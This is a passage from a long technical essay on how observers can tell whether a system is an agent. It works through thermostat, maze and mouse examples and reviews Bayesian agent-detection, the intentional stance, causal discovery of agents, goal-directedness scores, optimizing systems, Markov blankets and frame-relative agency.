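For the device mixture, suppose the observer learns a separate rate for each sensor reading: how often the heater is on when it is cold, and how often when it is mild. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first, the probability that the heater is on for all five cold days is 1/6. The probability that it is off for all five mild days is also 1/6, so

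$$
M_d = \frac{1}{6} \times \frac{1}{6} = \frac{1}{36} \approx 0.0278, \qquad P(\text{agent}) = \frac{0.0456}{0.0456 + 0.0278} \approx 0.62
$$

On these assumptions, the heater is therefore slightly more likely to be an agent than a device. But the calculation doesn't identify the heater's goal, because "right temperature" and "wrong temperature" are equally probable. This is because every value of $\varepsilon$ has equal weight, which makes a system that always fails as likely as one that always succeeds.

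We could require $\varepsilon$ to be below one half, so that an agent must succeed more often than it fails. "Right temperature" then gets over 99% of the weight within the agent mixture. But the total stays at 0.0456, because the first goal gains exactly what the second loses, so the probability of "agent" remains 0.62. This flaw matters less in the maze, where each step has one best move and three others. Any particular sequence of ten failures is therefore 59,049 times less probable than ten successes.

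### How the choice of models changes the answer

The device mixture could use four fixed rules instead of the learned rates: on, off, on if cold, and on if mild. Suppose each rule has weight 1/4 and never makes a mistake. Only "on if cold" predicts the record perfectly, so the mixture gives the record a probability of 1/4. The probability of "agent" then falls from 0.62 to about 0.15.

That comparison is unfair to the agent mixture, which has to allow for mistakes while the fixed rules don't. If the rules allow for the same mistakes, the two sides tie at 0.5 on every possible record, because each of the four goals leads to the same actions as one of the four rules. Orseau and colleagues similarly place the thermostat on a "knife edge" because its goal and its rule take about the same effort to state. They contrast it with the part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves without searching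 ahead. Describing that part as a device takes a huge list of numbers, while its goal, winning at Go, can be stated very briefly.

| Device models | Length of record | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|
| A learned rate for each reading | 10 days | 0.62 |
| A learned rate for each reading and previous setting | 10 alternating days | 0.73 |
| Four fixed rules without mistakes | 10 days | 0.15 |
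| Four fixed rules with mistakes | 10 days | 0.50 |
| A learned rate for each reading | 100 days | 0.93 |
| Four fixed rules without mistakes | 100 days | 0.02 |

The second row is closest to the maze experiment, where the device models also took the last action into account. It has more rates to learn, so it spreads its predictions more thinly, and "agent" does better. (The first day has no previous setting and counts as a case of its own.)

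A longer record doesn't necessarily make these choices matter less. With 100 days, half cold and half mild, and no mistakes, the two answers move further apart, to 0.93 and 0.02. The longer record further penalizes the learned-rate device for having two rates where the agent has one error rate, and further penalizes the agent for allowing for mistakes that never happen. Orseau and colleagues argue that the effect of the initial weights fades quickly when the device mixture contains every computable rule, but that doesn't help an observer with a small, hand-made set of rules like the one they used in the maze.

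The list of goals matters at least as much. Suppose the heater has jammed and stays on for all ten days. The goal "always on" fits perfectly, and the arithmetic gives 0.62, the same as for the working thermostat. If the list contains only the two temperature goals, the thermostat's result rises to 0.77 and the jammed heater's falls to 0.01. The shorter list distinguishes the two, but someone had to decide that "always on" should not count as a possible goal for a heater. An observer should write down the list before seeing the record, because choosing goals afterward would repeat the mistake with the lectern.

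### The boundary comes first

As with empowerment and plasticity, this calculation requires choosing a boundary first. Orseau and colleagues assume "a clearly identified system", so their method tests one proposed boundary at a time.

In the ten-day record, we can treat the weather as the system and the heater as its input. The weather's possible goals are to match the heater, to mismatch it, to always be cold, and to always be mild. The numbers are the same as before, so the reactive weather is also an agent with probability 0.62.

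A goal also predicts the heating element's behaviour if we draw the boundary around its coil of wire and count the thermostat's switch as its input. The coil is hot on the five days when the switch is on and cold on the five days when it is off, exactly as we would predict if its goal were to obey the switch. The thermostat's score of 0.62 is therefore no reason to draw the boundary around the thermostat rather than the coil.

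The heater and the weather don't get equal values on every record. For the earlier 100-day record, with the thermostat that worked nine days out of ten, the same calculation with learned rates gives 0.75 for the heater as the system and 0.14 for the weather. The heater made mistakes on 10% of cold days and 10% of mild days, so a single error rate describes it well. The weather, treated as the system, failed to match the heater on 21% of the days when the heater was on but only 5% of those when it was off, which a device with two rates describes better.

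This is the same regularity that earlier made "day" and "match" the better pair of variables. It gives some evidence about the direction of influence, but it depends on how the mistakes are distributed and has little to do with goals. A thermostat whose relay stuck only in cold weather would lose the advantage but would be just as much a thermostat. Unplugging the heater for a day would test the direction of influence far more directly.

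### Every deterministic rule is the best policy for some goal

The maze calculation held the map fixed and tested which goal fitted the path. If the observer can also choose what the system believes about its surroundings, it is much easier to find a goal that fits. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) study this case in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They pair a system's policy with an imagined environment that includes a success signal the system can't see. A policy is optimal for that environment if no other policy has a higher chance of producing success at least once.

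The imagined environment represents the system's beliefs and goal together, and it needn't resemble the real one. Every policy is optimal for an environment in which success never occurs, since all policies do equally badly there. A stricter condition is that the policy must do better than every other one. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, prove that a policy meets this condition for some environment exactly when it is deterministic, meaning that it never acts at random.

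The proof that every deterministic policy qualifies uses an environment built around that policy. The environment sends random sensor readings and has a 3/4 chance of signalling success at each step, as long as the system does what the policy prescribes. After the first departure from the policy, it never signals success again. A system that always follows the policy will certainly succeed eventually, because its chance of failing $n$ times in a row is $(1/4)^n$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. A system that departs from it on the third step has a $(1/4)^3 = 1/64$ chance of never succeeding. Because the random readings allow every situation to arise, any other policy has some chance of departing from this one and so isn't certain to succeed.

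The other half of the proof concerns policies that sometimes act at random. Suppose a heater tosses a coin on the first day to decide whether to be on. Its chance of success is the average of the chances for a heater that is on that day and a heater that is off. An average can't be higher than both of its numbers, so at least one of those heaters does at least as well as the one that tosses a coin. The coin-tossing policy therefore can't be the only best policy. McGregor and colleagues show that any random policy splits up in this way.

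The condition separates regular behaviour from random behaviour, but it doesn't separate agents from other things. The thermostat, the jammed heater and a thermostat wired backwards are all deterministic, so each is the uniquely best policy for some set of beliefs and goals. For example, the backwards thermostat could be assigned the belief that heating the room on a cold day would permanently ruin its chances of reaching its goal. The thermostat that makes a random mistake one day in ten fails the condition, although it is a better candidate for agency than the jammed heater.

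Limited memory changes this. McGregor and colleagues adapt a standard puzzle about an absent-minded driver who wants to take the second exit but can't remember whether any exits have gone by. A driver who always turns takes the first exit, and one who never turns takes none. If the driver turns with probability $p$ at each exit, the chance of taking the second is $(1-p)p$, which is highest at $p = 1/2$. The only optimal policy for a driver with no memory is therefore a random one.

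McGregor and colleagues present their theorem as a challenge to methods like that of Orseau and colleagues, which identify agents from behaviour alone. The theorem defeats any test that only checks whether a suitable goal exists. A test that gives complicated goals less weight can still work, because the environment in the proof contains a complete copy of the policy. Describing the system as believing in that environment therefore takes at least as long as stating the policy directly, and predicts nothing more. But the decision then depends on how one measures complexity, and little on whether the system acts optimally.

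When several attributions fit the same system, the theorem also doesn't determine which to prefer, and McGregor and colleagues concede that they have no way yet to judge which beliefs are better or more natural. They suspect that the answer depends on limits on memory and computing power, of the kind that affect the absent-minded driver.

### Beliefs that hold together over time

McGregor and colleagues show that if a system follows an optimal policy, the beliefs attributed to it can continue to fit its behaviour over time. After each step, the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated version of the imagined environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, with the added condition that the system must reason as if it had not yet succeeded.

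An observer who expects a system to act on the most likely situation can predict the wrong action. Suppose a system needs only one success. After its first step, there is a 90% chance that it has already succeeded, in which case action A would bring a second success. There is a 10% chance that it hasn't, in which case only action B would bring the first. The system can't tell which is true, so it should always choose B, as if the more likely situation were impossible.

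Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, put a stronger condition on beliefs by looking inside the system. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't directly see the state of the world.) Their interpretation assigns a belief $\psi(m)$ to each internal state $m$ of the machine. Two conditions have to hold:

$$
\psi(m') = \text{Bayes}\big(\psi(m),\, \omega(m),\, i\big), \qquad \omega(m) = \pi^*\big(\psi(m)\big)
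$$

An interpretation is consistent if it meets two conditions. First, when input $i$ moves the machine from state $m$ to state $m'$, the new state must stand for the belief that Bayes' rule derives from the old belief, the action $\omega(m)$ and the input. Second, the action must be the best one, $\pi^*$, for the current belief.

Biehl and Virgo check one worked example in which a machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability that a hidden state is 1 rather than 2. If the number is 0 and the next input is 1, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of 0.25, and the machine's number also moves to 0.25. If it moved to 0.3, this interpretation would fail, whatever the machine did next.

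For a thermostat, the internal state might be whether its metal strip is bent or straight. In one consistent interpretation, the thermostat is certain that the day is cold when the strip is bent and certain that it is mild when the strip is straight, and its goal is the right temperature. Another interpretation swaps the two beliefs. The thermostat then also believes that its sensor reads "cold" on mild days, and its goal is the wrong temperature. Under both interpretations, the thermostat updates its beliefs correctly, and heating when the strip is bent serves its goal. The jammed heater also has a consistent interpretation, in which it has a single unchanging belief and wants to be on.

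So consistency is a different requirement from prediction. Biehl and Virgo say explicitly that beliefs can be consistent and false, because the conditions don't refer to the machine's real surroundings. Their method can rule out a proposed interpretation, but it requires complete knowledge of how the internal states change, and anyone with that knowledge can already predict the machine without mentioning beliefs. The method also takes the machine's boundary as given, which they acknowledge is a restriction.

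### Agency that vanishes under close inspection

One notion of agency depends on whether attributing goals to a system helps an observer predict it. An observer with complete knowledge of the system gains nothing from doing so, but one who knows less can. Suppose a resident calls a heating engineer because the radiators are cold. The resident doesn't know enough about heating to predict which valve the engineer will turn or which part she will replace. But because the resident knows her goal, they can predict with some confidence that the house will be warm by evening.

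Demski calls this Vingean agency, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about how hard it is to predict minds cleverer than one's own. It is strongest when the observer thinks the other party knows everything the observer knows and more. The observer then has little reason to track the other party's beliefs separately. If the engineer goes straight to the boiler, the resident can conclude that the fault is probably there.

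Vingean agency depends on the observer and disappears if the observer learns enough. An apprentice who has watched the engineer for years may be able to predict each of her steps, so knowing her goal no longer improves the apprentice's predictions, even though the engineer hasn't changed. Almost anyone could predict the simple thermostat this well after a minute with its wiring diagram. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on Dennett's work, therefore recommends asking how much sense it makes to treat a system as an agent, given the information we have, instead of asking whether it is one.

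Orseau and colleagues also call the question observer-relative, because the answer depends on what the observer already knows and how efficiently the observer can use each description. But their calculation doesn't capture the engineer's case. It scores predictions of individual actions, so the observer has to work out which action is best for each goal. This was easy in the maze. When a Go program plays better than the observer, the observer can easily state its goal but can't calculate the best moves for achieving it. The calculation is therefore hardest for systems with the most Vingean agency. The observer can still test the goal against results, for example by predicting that the program will win and counting how often it does.

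## Testing with causal experiments and physical boundaries

A thermostat that responds to the weather and weather that responds to a heater can produce identical logs. The tests so far either scored the two cases equally or distinguished them only by the pattern of their mistakes. An experimenter can distinguish them directly by forcing one variable to a value and watching whether the other changes.

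### Forcing the sensor and forcing the heater

The thermostat in the earlier 100-day record works nine days out of ten. On some randomly chosen days, the experimenter holds an ice pack against the sensor so that it reads "cold". If the heater follows the sensor, it will be on for about 90% of those days, including the mild ones. If the weather follows the heater, the sensor only measures the result, so the ice pack doesn't affect the heater, which is on for its usual 34% of days.

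On other random days, the experimenter bypasses the thermostat and switches the heater on by hand. In the record, 27 of the 34 days with the heater on were cold. Weather that follows the heater should therefore be cold on about 79% of the forced days, but if the heater has no effect on the weather, only the usual 30% will be cold:

$$
P(\text{cold} \mid \text{heater on}) = \tfrac{27}{34} \approx 0.79, \qquad P(\text{cold} \mid do(\text{heater on})) = \tfrac{30}{100} = 0.30
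$$

The symbol $do$ means that someone intervened to set the heater instead of observing that it was on. Suppose it is cold on three of ten days when the heater is set this way. That result is about 280 times more likely if the heater has no effect on the weather than if the weather depends on the heater.

The log's four counts couldn't show this. Recording the times would help, since a thermostat turns the heater on after the cold arrives, but time order can also mislead. A resident who reads the forecast may turn the heater on the evening before a cold spell, so the heater comes on first without causing the cold.

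Knowing the direction of influence isn't enough to identify an agent. Forcing the switch changes the temperature of the heating coil, and forcing the air below zero freezes a puddle, but neither the coil nor the puddle is a good candidate for an agent. These experiments change a system's inputs, but testing whether a system acts for the sake of its effects requires changing those effects.

### Changing what the actions do

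*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change it if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water as well as any rock could, but it would not change size if the pipe were wider.

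Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse heads left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up where it was heading only with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise on the left. A mouse that heads right gets the cheese with probability

$$
pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70
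$$

and a mouse that heads left gets it with probability 0.30. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that $q = 0.1$, the two numbers swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will head left. The same happens if the ice changes so that $p = 0.25$. If both change, heading right is best again.

To turn this into a procedure, Kenton and colleagues distinguish object-level variables, which describe what happens on one occasion, from mechanism variables. Each object-level variable has one mechanism variable, which determines how the object-level variable depends on its causes.

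| Object-level variable | Its mechanism variable |
|---|---|
| Direction the mouse chooses, $D$ | The mouse's rule for choosing, $\tilde{D}$ |
| Square the mouse ends up in, $X$ | How slippery the ice is, $\tilde{X}$ |
| Whether the mouse gets the cheese, $U$ | Where the cheese tends to be, $\tilde{U}$ |

Carrying the mouse to the left-hand square in a single trial changes an object-level variable, and the mouse has no chance to adapt. Changing the ice for all later trials changes a mechanism variable, and the experimenter waits until the mouse has finished learning before looking at its new rule.

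The procedure has four steps:

1. Take two variables, hold all the others fixed, and vary one. If the other changes, draw an arrow to it. Repeat for every ordered pair.
2. For each arrow from one mechanism $\tilde{W}$ to another mechanism $\tilde{V}$, stop $W$ from affecting anything else. Keep the arrow as a candidate only if $\tilde{V}$ still responds to $\tilde{W}$.
3. Now stop $V$ from affecting anything else. If $\tilde{V}$ still responds, it isn't responding because of what $V$ brings about, so reject the arrow.
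4. Each arrow that passes both checks runs from the mechanism of a goal to the mechanism of a decision. Decisions and goals that such arrows connect belong to one agent.

The arrow from $\tilde{U}$ to $\tilde{D}$ passes for the mouse. Getting the cheese affects nothing else in the model, so step 2 changes nothing, and if the mouse's direction no longer affected its position, it would have no reason to respond to where the cheese is. The arrow from $\tilde{X}$ to $\tilde{D}$ fails at step 2 because the mouse stops adjusting to the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The procedure therefore identifies the direction as a decision, the cheese as its goal, and position as only a means to that goal.

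Even this small model has six variables and so 30 ordered pairs, each of which may need testing under many settings of the other four. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the right decisions and goals, but only under five assumptions. Two are very demanding: agents respond optimally to every change, and the experimenter can impose any deterministic rule on how a variable depends on its causes. A real mouse that failed to adapt might just be slow to learn.

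### Rewiring the heater

Suppose someone rewires the heater so that "on" cools the room. It now lowers the temperature of the 14 °C room from the first example by 8 degrees instead of raising it by 8. The sensor reads "cold", the metal strip bends and closes the circuit as before, and the room settles at 6 °C instead of 22 °C. The thermostat's rule is still "on if cold", so the procedure finds no arrow from the heater's effect to that rule and therefore no decision.

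Kenton and colleagues use the same example and also conclude that an existing thermostat isn't an agent, because it will not adapt. But its designers would probably have designed it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent. Similarly, they count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

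This suggests that the options in the four rows of the thermostat's Cartesian frame belong more naturally to the designer, or to the designer and thermostat together, than to the thermostat alone. A designer who knows about the rewiring could move the device from one row to another, but the device can't do so itself.

But including the creation process makes the test much easier to pass. Designers choose heating coils because they get hot, and would choose something else if hot coils cooled rooms, so the coil and its designer together pass. A rock that fits a pipe by accident fails, but if a plumber picked it to block the pipe, the rock and the plumber together pass. Almost any designed object would pass when combined with its designer, and in most of these cases only the designer adapts.

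| Candidate | Does forcing its input change its output? | Does its rule change when its output has a different effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Weather, with the heater as input | no | no |
| Jammed heater | no | no |
| Heating coil | yes | no |
| Installed thermostat | yes | no |
| Thermostat that learns which setting warms the room | yes | yes, after some days |
| Resident at the dial | yes | yes, on noticing the cold |
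| Thermostat with its designer | yes | yes, if the designer knows |

The right-hand column depends on how long the experimenter waits. After an hour, the thermostat in the rewired house is making a cold room colder. After a day, the resident has noticed and switched it off, so the household as a whole has adapted. The column also depends on what the candidate can find out. A resident who doesn't know about the rewiring may respond to the cold by turning the dial up, which makes the room colder still, but this wouldn't show that the resident has no goals.

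This test improves on the ten-day calculation, which couldn't use how a system would adapt to distinguish a resident-like system from a jammed heater. Kenton and colleagues similarly criticise the method of Orseau and colleagues, which considers only what a system actually does and so might classify the rock as an agent. They add that when a system has very few possible behaviours, describing its policy in terms of a goal can't be shorter than stating the policy directly.

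### How the verdict depends on the variables

Kenton and colleagues state that whether something counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the model includes. Their example has three variables: a thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. When the model includes all three, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, because a change in the temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. If the modeller leaves out the readings instead, the blueprint is the decision and the thermometer is the goal.

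The three models don't contradict one another. When a model leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer's "mechanism" includes everything that led to its manufacture, so the designer's adaptability appears to be the thermometer's. The same could happen with the heater. If a modeller left out the wiring diagram and compared thermostats built for heating units with thermostats built for cooling units, they would find that the thermostat's rule responds to what "on" does.

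The number of agents can also change with the model's level of detail. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, one component (the actor) chooses actions using reward predictions from another (the critic). A detailed model has two agents, an actor that acts on the critic's predictions and a critic that tries to make them accurate. A coarser model has a single agent that wants reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both models as accurate. But they count it as a mistake that the procedure attributes all decisions to one agent when a human and a robot share exactly the same goal. The procedure could also treat a couple who both want the house at 20 °C as one agent.

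MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that the earlier paper never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. They give a mouse example with the same causal structure but don't label any variable as a mechanism, and the procedure then finds no agent. Two of the critics, MacDermott and Tom Everitt, also worked on the earlier paper.

### Measuring goal-directedness

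MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score for how well a goal predicts a system's choices. They work with an ordinary causal model, in which a modeller picks out a possible decision $D$ and a goal $U$, which gives each outcome a value. For a single decision made after observing $s$, they consider a family of imagined policies:

$$
\pi_\beta(d \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta \cdot \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]\big)
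$$

When $\beta$ is zero the policy chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. Each policy in the family is as random as it can be for its level of success, so it assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. The score compares the best predictor in the family with blind guessing among the $|D|$ possible actions:

$$
\text{score} = \max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(D \mid S) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right]
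$$

In the simplest example, a mouse sees some cheese and chooses between two directions. A mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always heads for it scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.

By the same formula, the thermostat that works nine days out of ten scores 0.37 for the goal of a comfortable room, and the weather scores zero. With this thermostat, cold and mild days are equally likely to end in a comfortable room, so a goal of comfort would not favor either kind of day. The formula breaks the tie in this case because the causal model already specifies that the heater follows the weather. A jammed heater also scores zero if cold and mild days are equally common.

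The score depends heavily on the choice of goal variable. If the goal can be about the heater's own state, the jammed heater gets the maximum 0.69 for the goal of being on. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend measuring goals over variables other than the system's own actions. They also note that a system that always does the worst thing scores as high as one that always does the best. A thermostat wired backwards would therefore score the same as a working one, unless one gave such systems a negative score.

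In a simulated grid with a cliff, widening the target from one square to four made the goal easier to reach. The score of the best policy for that goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. When the score was instead calculated using the best-fitting goal, it stayed between about 32 and 35, because the policy still headed for the nearest target squares.

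The measure and the adaptation test give different results for the installed thermostat. A reliable thermostat has the highest possible score for comfort, yet it would keep cooling a cold room after the rewiring. The score describes how well a goal predicts behaviour under present conditions. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring it again after interventions might separate real goals from ones that happen to fit. For someone trying to locate an agent, the difference in results suggests that comfort is a good summary of what the thermostat does, but that the reason for its rule lies with its maker.

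### Systems that set their own boundary

All these experiments start from a list of variables that somebody chose. Some researchers argue that living things are different because they draw the line between themselves and their surroundings. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, set three conditions for agency. An agent must distinguish itself from its environment (individuality), be an active source of its interactions with it (asymmetry), and regulate those interactions according to norms (normativity). They argue that even very simple proto-cells can meet the conditions. (Abel and colleagues draw on both these conditions and Kenton's test in arguing that agency depends on a frame.)

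In a cell, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals together so that the reactions can continue. A thermostat doesn't build or maintain its own case, which was made in a factory, and a person sets its target temperature.

To test individuality, a biologist could block one process at a time in a cell and record which others stop. The individual would be a group of processes that produce and sustain one another. To test for norms, the biologist could threaten that group, for example by adding a poison, and see whether the cell changes its exchanges with its surroundings in a way that keeps it intact.

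These are real measurements, but the observer still has to decide how far the group extends, because mutual dependence can include too much. A beaver builds a dam, the dam maintains the pond, and the pond protects the beaver. The beaver can manage without the dam for one night, but may not manage for several winters. Whether the dam is part of the individual depends on the period the observer considers and on how much help counts as sustaining something.

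Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, look for a system's coarse description of itself. For example, a bacterium's chemistry condenses many molecular events into the level of one signalling protein, and that level controls the movement of its flagella, the whip-like filaments it swims with. They call the first step internal coarse-graining and the second downward causation. They require an agent to have both, and its organization to come from its own activity instead of an outside design.

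They describe two gaps that such a system maintains. The internal gap lies between the state the system anticipates and the state that actually occurs, and it drives correction. The external gap lies between the system's own dynamics and an observer's model of them. Horibe and Suzuki use these ideas to classify several systems:

| System | Compresses its own details? | Does the result control the details? | Agent? |
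|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling stone | no | not applicable | no |
| Watt governor | no | yes | no |
| Deep learning system | yes | yes | no, because designers set its objective |
| Bacterium | yes | yes | yes, minimally |
| Human | yes | yes | yes, to the highest degree |

A Watt governor regulates a steam engine with spinning arms that rise as the engine speeds up and close the steam valve. Horibe and Suzuki say that the governor compresses no information because the coupling is direct and physical. By the same reasoning, a thermostat with a bending metal strip presumably compresses none either. But the strip reduces an enormous number of possible air states to "bent" or "straight", much as the signalling protein summarises the bacterium's chemistry. Someone has to judge which of these counts as compression. Horibe and Suzuki list several information measures that could help, but concede that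 such measures are external evaluations.

The requirement that the organization come from the system itself is even harder to apply. Horibe and Suzuki's evidence includes the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which reduces its respiration when the temperature rises, because warmth usually comes before a loss of oxygen. When experimenters reversed that relationship, the bacteria evolved to weaken the response. The lineage adapted over generations, but a single bacterium might have kept its old rule, like the thermostat after the rewiring. Horibe and Suzuki count evolution as part of how the bacterium organizes itself, but training as an outside influence on a deep learning system. They leave the observer to decide where to draw the boundary between a system and its history.

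Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, set aside how a system separates itself from its environment. They place the important line between two levels inside the system. The lower level contains physical quantities such as neural activity, and it includes the body and the environment together. The upper level contains rules in symbolic form, which can change according to a law of their own:

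$$
x_{t+1} = p\big(x_t,\ \text{error}(c_t, x_t)\big), \qquad c_{T+1} = P(c_T, w_T)
$$

In this simplified version of Ohmura and colleagues' equations, $x$ is the physical state, $c$ specifies the equations the system adjusts to satisfy, and $w$ stands for other influences on $c$. The error measures how far the system is from satisfying those equations, and the lower level adjusts to reduce this error. In their example, two neural networks adjust until applying them in either order gives the same result. When the law $P$ replaces that equation with another, the error changes and the system starts to move again. Ohmura and colleagues identify $P$ with the "I" that initiates an action.

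A programmable thermostat has a similar structure, because its schedule replaces one target with another and the heater then brings the room closer to the new target. Ohmura and colleagues would object to a target such as 20 °C, since an absolute value depends on a scale that the system didn't set itself. They require targets that are relations between the system's own parts.

To apply their definition, an experimenter would have to change $c$ without directly changing $x$, then see whether $x$ changes in response. They admit that it is unclear how to do this in a real brain. The result also depends on which variables the modeller chooses. The symbols in $c$ must be stored in something physical, such as memory cells or synapses. If the modeller includes that storage in $x$, one law covers both levels and the description no longer separates them.

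Markov blankets offer a statistical way to look for a boundary. The Markov blanket of some variables $Z$ is the smallest set $B$ such that, once we know $B$, the remaining variables $S$ give no further information about $Z$. In a model with only the weather, the sensor and the heater, the sensor is the heater's blanket. Judea Pearl introduced blankets as a tool for reasoning about networks of variables. Karl Friston's free energy principle, a theory of self-organizing systems, uses them as the physical boundaries of things. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2020), in *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, object that treating blankets as physical boundaries needs strong extra assumptions, because the original blanket is only an instrument for working with a model. For example, if we add the thermostat's metal strip to the heater model, the blanket moves from the sensor reading to the strip,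 although nothing in the house has changed. *The empire strikes back* (2021) replies that both uses express one idea in different mathematical settings, static inference and changing systems. That may be right, but the blanket still depends on which variables we choose. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) argues from two standard models that blankets are also hard to obtain in systems away from equilibrium, which include living things.

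### Optimizing systems

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) describes goal-like behaviour without separating an agent from its environment. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations, called the basin of attraction, towards a small set of target configurations, and continues to do so despite disturbances along the way.

One example is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. The program still arrives at the same answer if someone overwrites the guess while it is running. A ball in a valley also qualifies, and so does a tree, which keeps growing towards its full size after losing a branch. Billiard balls don't qualify, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite doesn't qualify either, because it stays in whatever new orbit a push gives it.

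Flint doesn't expect every optimizing system to divide into a part that optimizes and a part it acts on. A robot moving a vase divides that way, but a tree doesn't. A person needs a liver to earn money, but Flint thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the liver is the part that optimizes the person's income, just as it would be a mistake to ask whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

The heated room shows what an observer still has to choose. Set a thermostat to 15 °C on the cold evening from the first example. With the window shut, the heater needs to run for about one eighth of the time. With the window open, which takes away 6 degrees, it needs to run for about seven eighths. Other arrangements settle at other temperatures:

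| Arrangement | Window shut | Window open |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat set to 15 °C | 15 °C | 15 °C |
| Heater jammed on | 22 °C | 16 °C |
| Heater off | 14 °C | 8 °C |
| Thermostat set to 15 °C, heater rewired to cool | 6 °C | 0 °C |

If the only disturbance is a burst of warm or cold air, each of the four rooms returns to its own temperature, so all four are optimizing systems, including the unheated room and the one where the thermostat makes things worse. If the disturbances include opening the window, and the target is a single temperature, only the first room still qualifies. If the target is instead anything from 16 to 22 °C, the room with the jammed heater qualifies again.

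The target set must also be small compared with the basin, which requires some way to measure the size of each. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the water starts inside and stays inside, so the basin is no larger than the target. The universe moves towards disorder, but almost all its possible configurations are already disordered, so Flint counts it as an extremely weak optimizing system at best. The observer must also set a time limit or assume an outside power supply, because every heater and tree eventually breaks down.

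Flint describes two further properties that help connect optimizing systems with agents. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom of the valley makes the system more robust, since the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. Retargetability is whether a tiny change can give the system a different target. Turning a thermostat's dial changes its target, whereas moving the low point of a valley takes a lot of digging. Kenton and colleagues doubt that retargetability can identify an agent's decisions, because intervening on almost any variable changes the outcome.

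A critical review published with *The ground of optimization* observes that the definition is close to the standard mathematical idea of an attractor. It adds that the condition about disturbances is redundant, because a system must return after any disturbance that leaves it inside its basin. Whether the definition covers opening the window then depends on what we choose to include in the configuration. If we include the window's position, opening it moves the room to another point, and the room returns if that point lies in the basin. If we leave the window's position out, opening it changes the law by which the room's temperature evolves, which the definition doesn't cover.

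The same review argues that agency requires learning as well as optimization. An agent can steer many worlds towards its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. The thermostat set to 15 °C can cope with an open window or a shut one, but not with a heater that cools, whereas a resident can cope with all three. Anyone using this standard to find an agent in the house therefore has to specify which worlds the agent should be able to handle.

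## Whether a chosen boundary makes agency arbitrary

Every test of agency so far has needed something the system itself doesn't supply, such as a boundary, a list of goals or a range of disturbances. If people have to choose these things, and different choices give different answers, the question of whether a system is an agent may seem to have no real answer. Abel and colleagues argue that agency always depends on such commitments, which they call arbitrary. Their evidence supports the claim that agency depends on these commitments much better than the claim that the commitments are arbitrary.

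### Four claims about reference frames

Abel and colleagues define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. They adapt the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues into four: a boundary around the system, actions that originate inside it, a goal, and behaviour that adapts to inputs in pursuit of the goal. Their reference frame is a set of four commitments, each used to decide whether one of these conditions holds. It includes more than a Cartesian frame, which has no goals and no standard for what counts as adapting.

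Abel and colleagues claim that nearly every agent has many plausible boundaries. One example is Bohr's stick, and another is a learning program that passes its observations through a neural network. The agent could be the whole program, including its random-number generator, or only the last few layers of the network. Jiang showed that quantities such as the optimal policy can change with this choice. Abel and colleagues concede that boundaries may be a special case, because someone who moves the boundary seems to be asking about a different system, so they don't rest the argument on boundaries alone.

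Their claim about the source of action rests on a comparison between a wall that a wrecking ball knocks down and a bird that flaps its wings. The wall moves, but the energy came from the ball and its operator, whereas the bird seems to start the movement itself. Making this difference exact requires a causal model, and the answer then depends on which variables the model includes, as in the example of the thermometer and its blueprint.

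Abel and colleagues claim that any system with outputs can look as if it has a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A precise version of this problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning. If every outcome earns zero reward, every policy earns the same total and is therefore optimal, so the zero reward fits whatever a system does. Researchers exclude such solutions by adding a principle, such as a preference for simple rewards. Abel and colleagues conclude that whether a system meaningfully has a goal depends on which principle one adopts.

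Adaptation raises a similar problem. A thermostat's output changes with the weather while its rule stays the same, so it adapts if any change in output counts, but not if only a change of rule does. Abel and colleagues cite an earlier theorem, from a group that included several of them, that any policy counts as adaptive or not depending on which changes in behaviour one treats as meaningful.

From these four claims they infer that any measurement of a system's agency must be relative to a frame. They say that the argument is philosophical, and that they have neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a proof.

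### From a choice to an arbitrary choice

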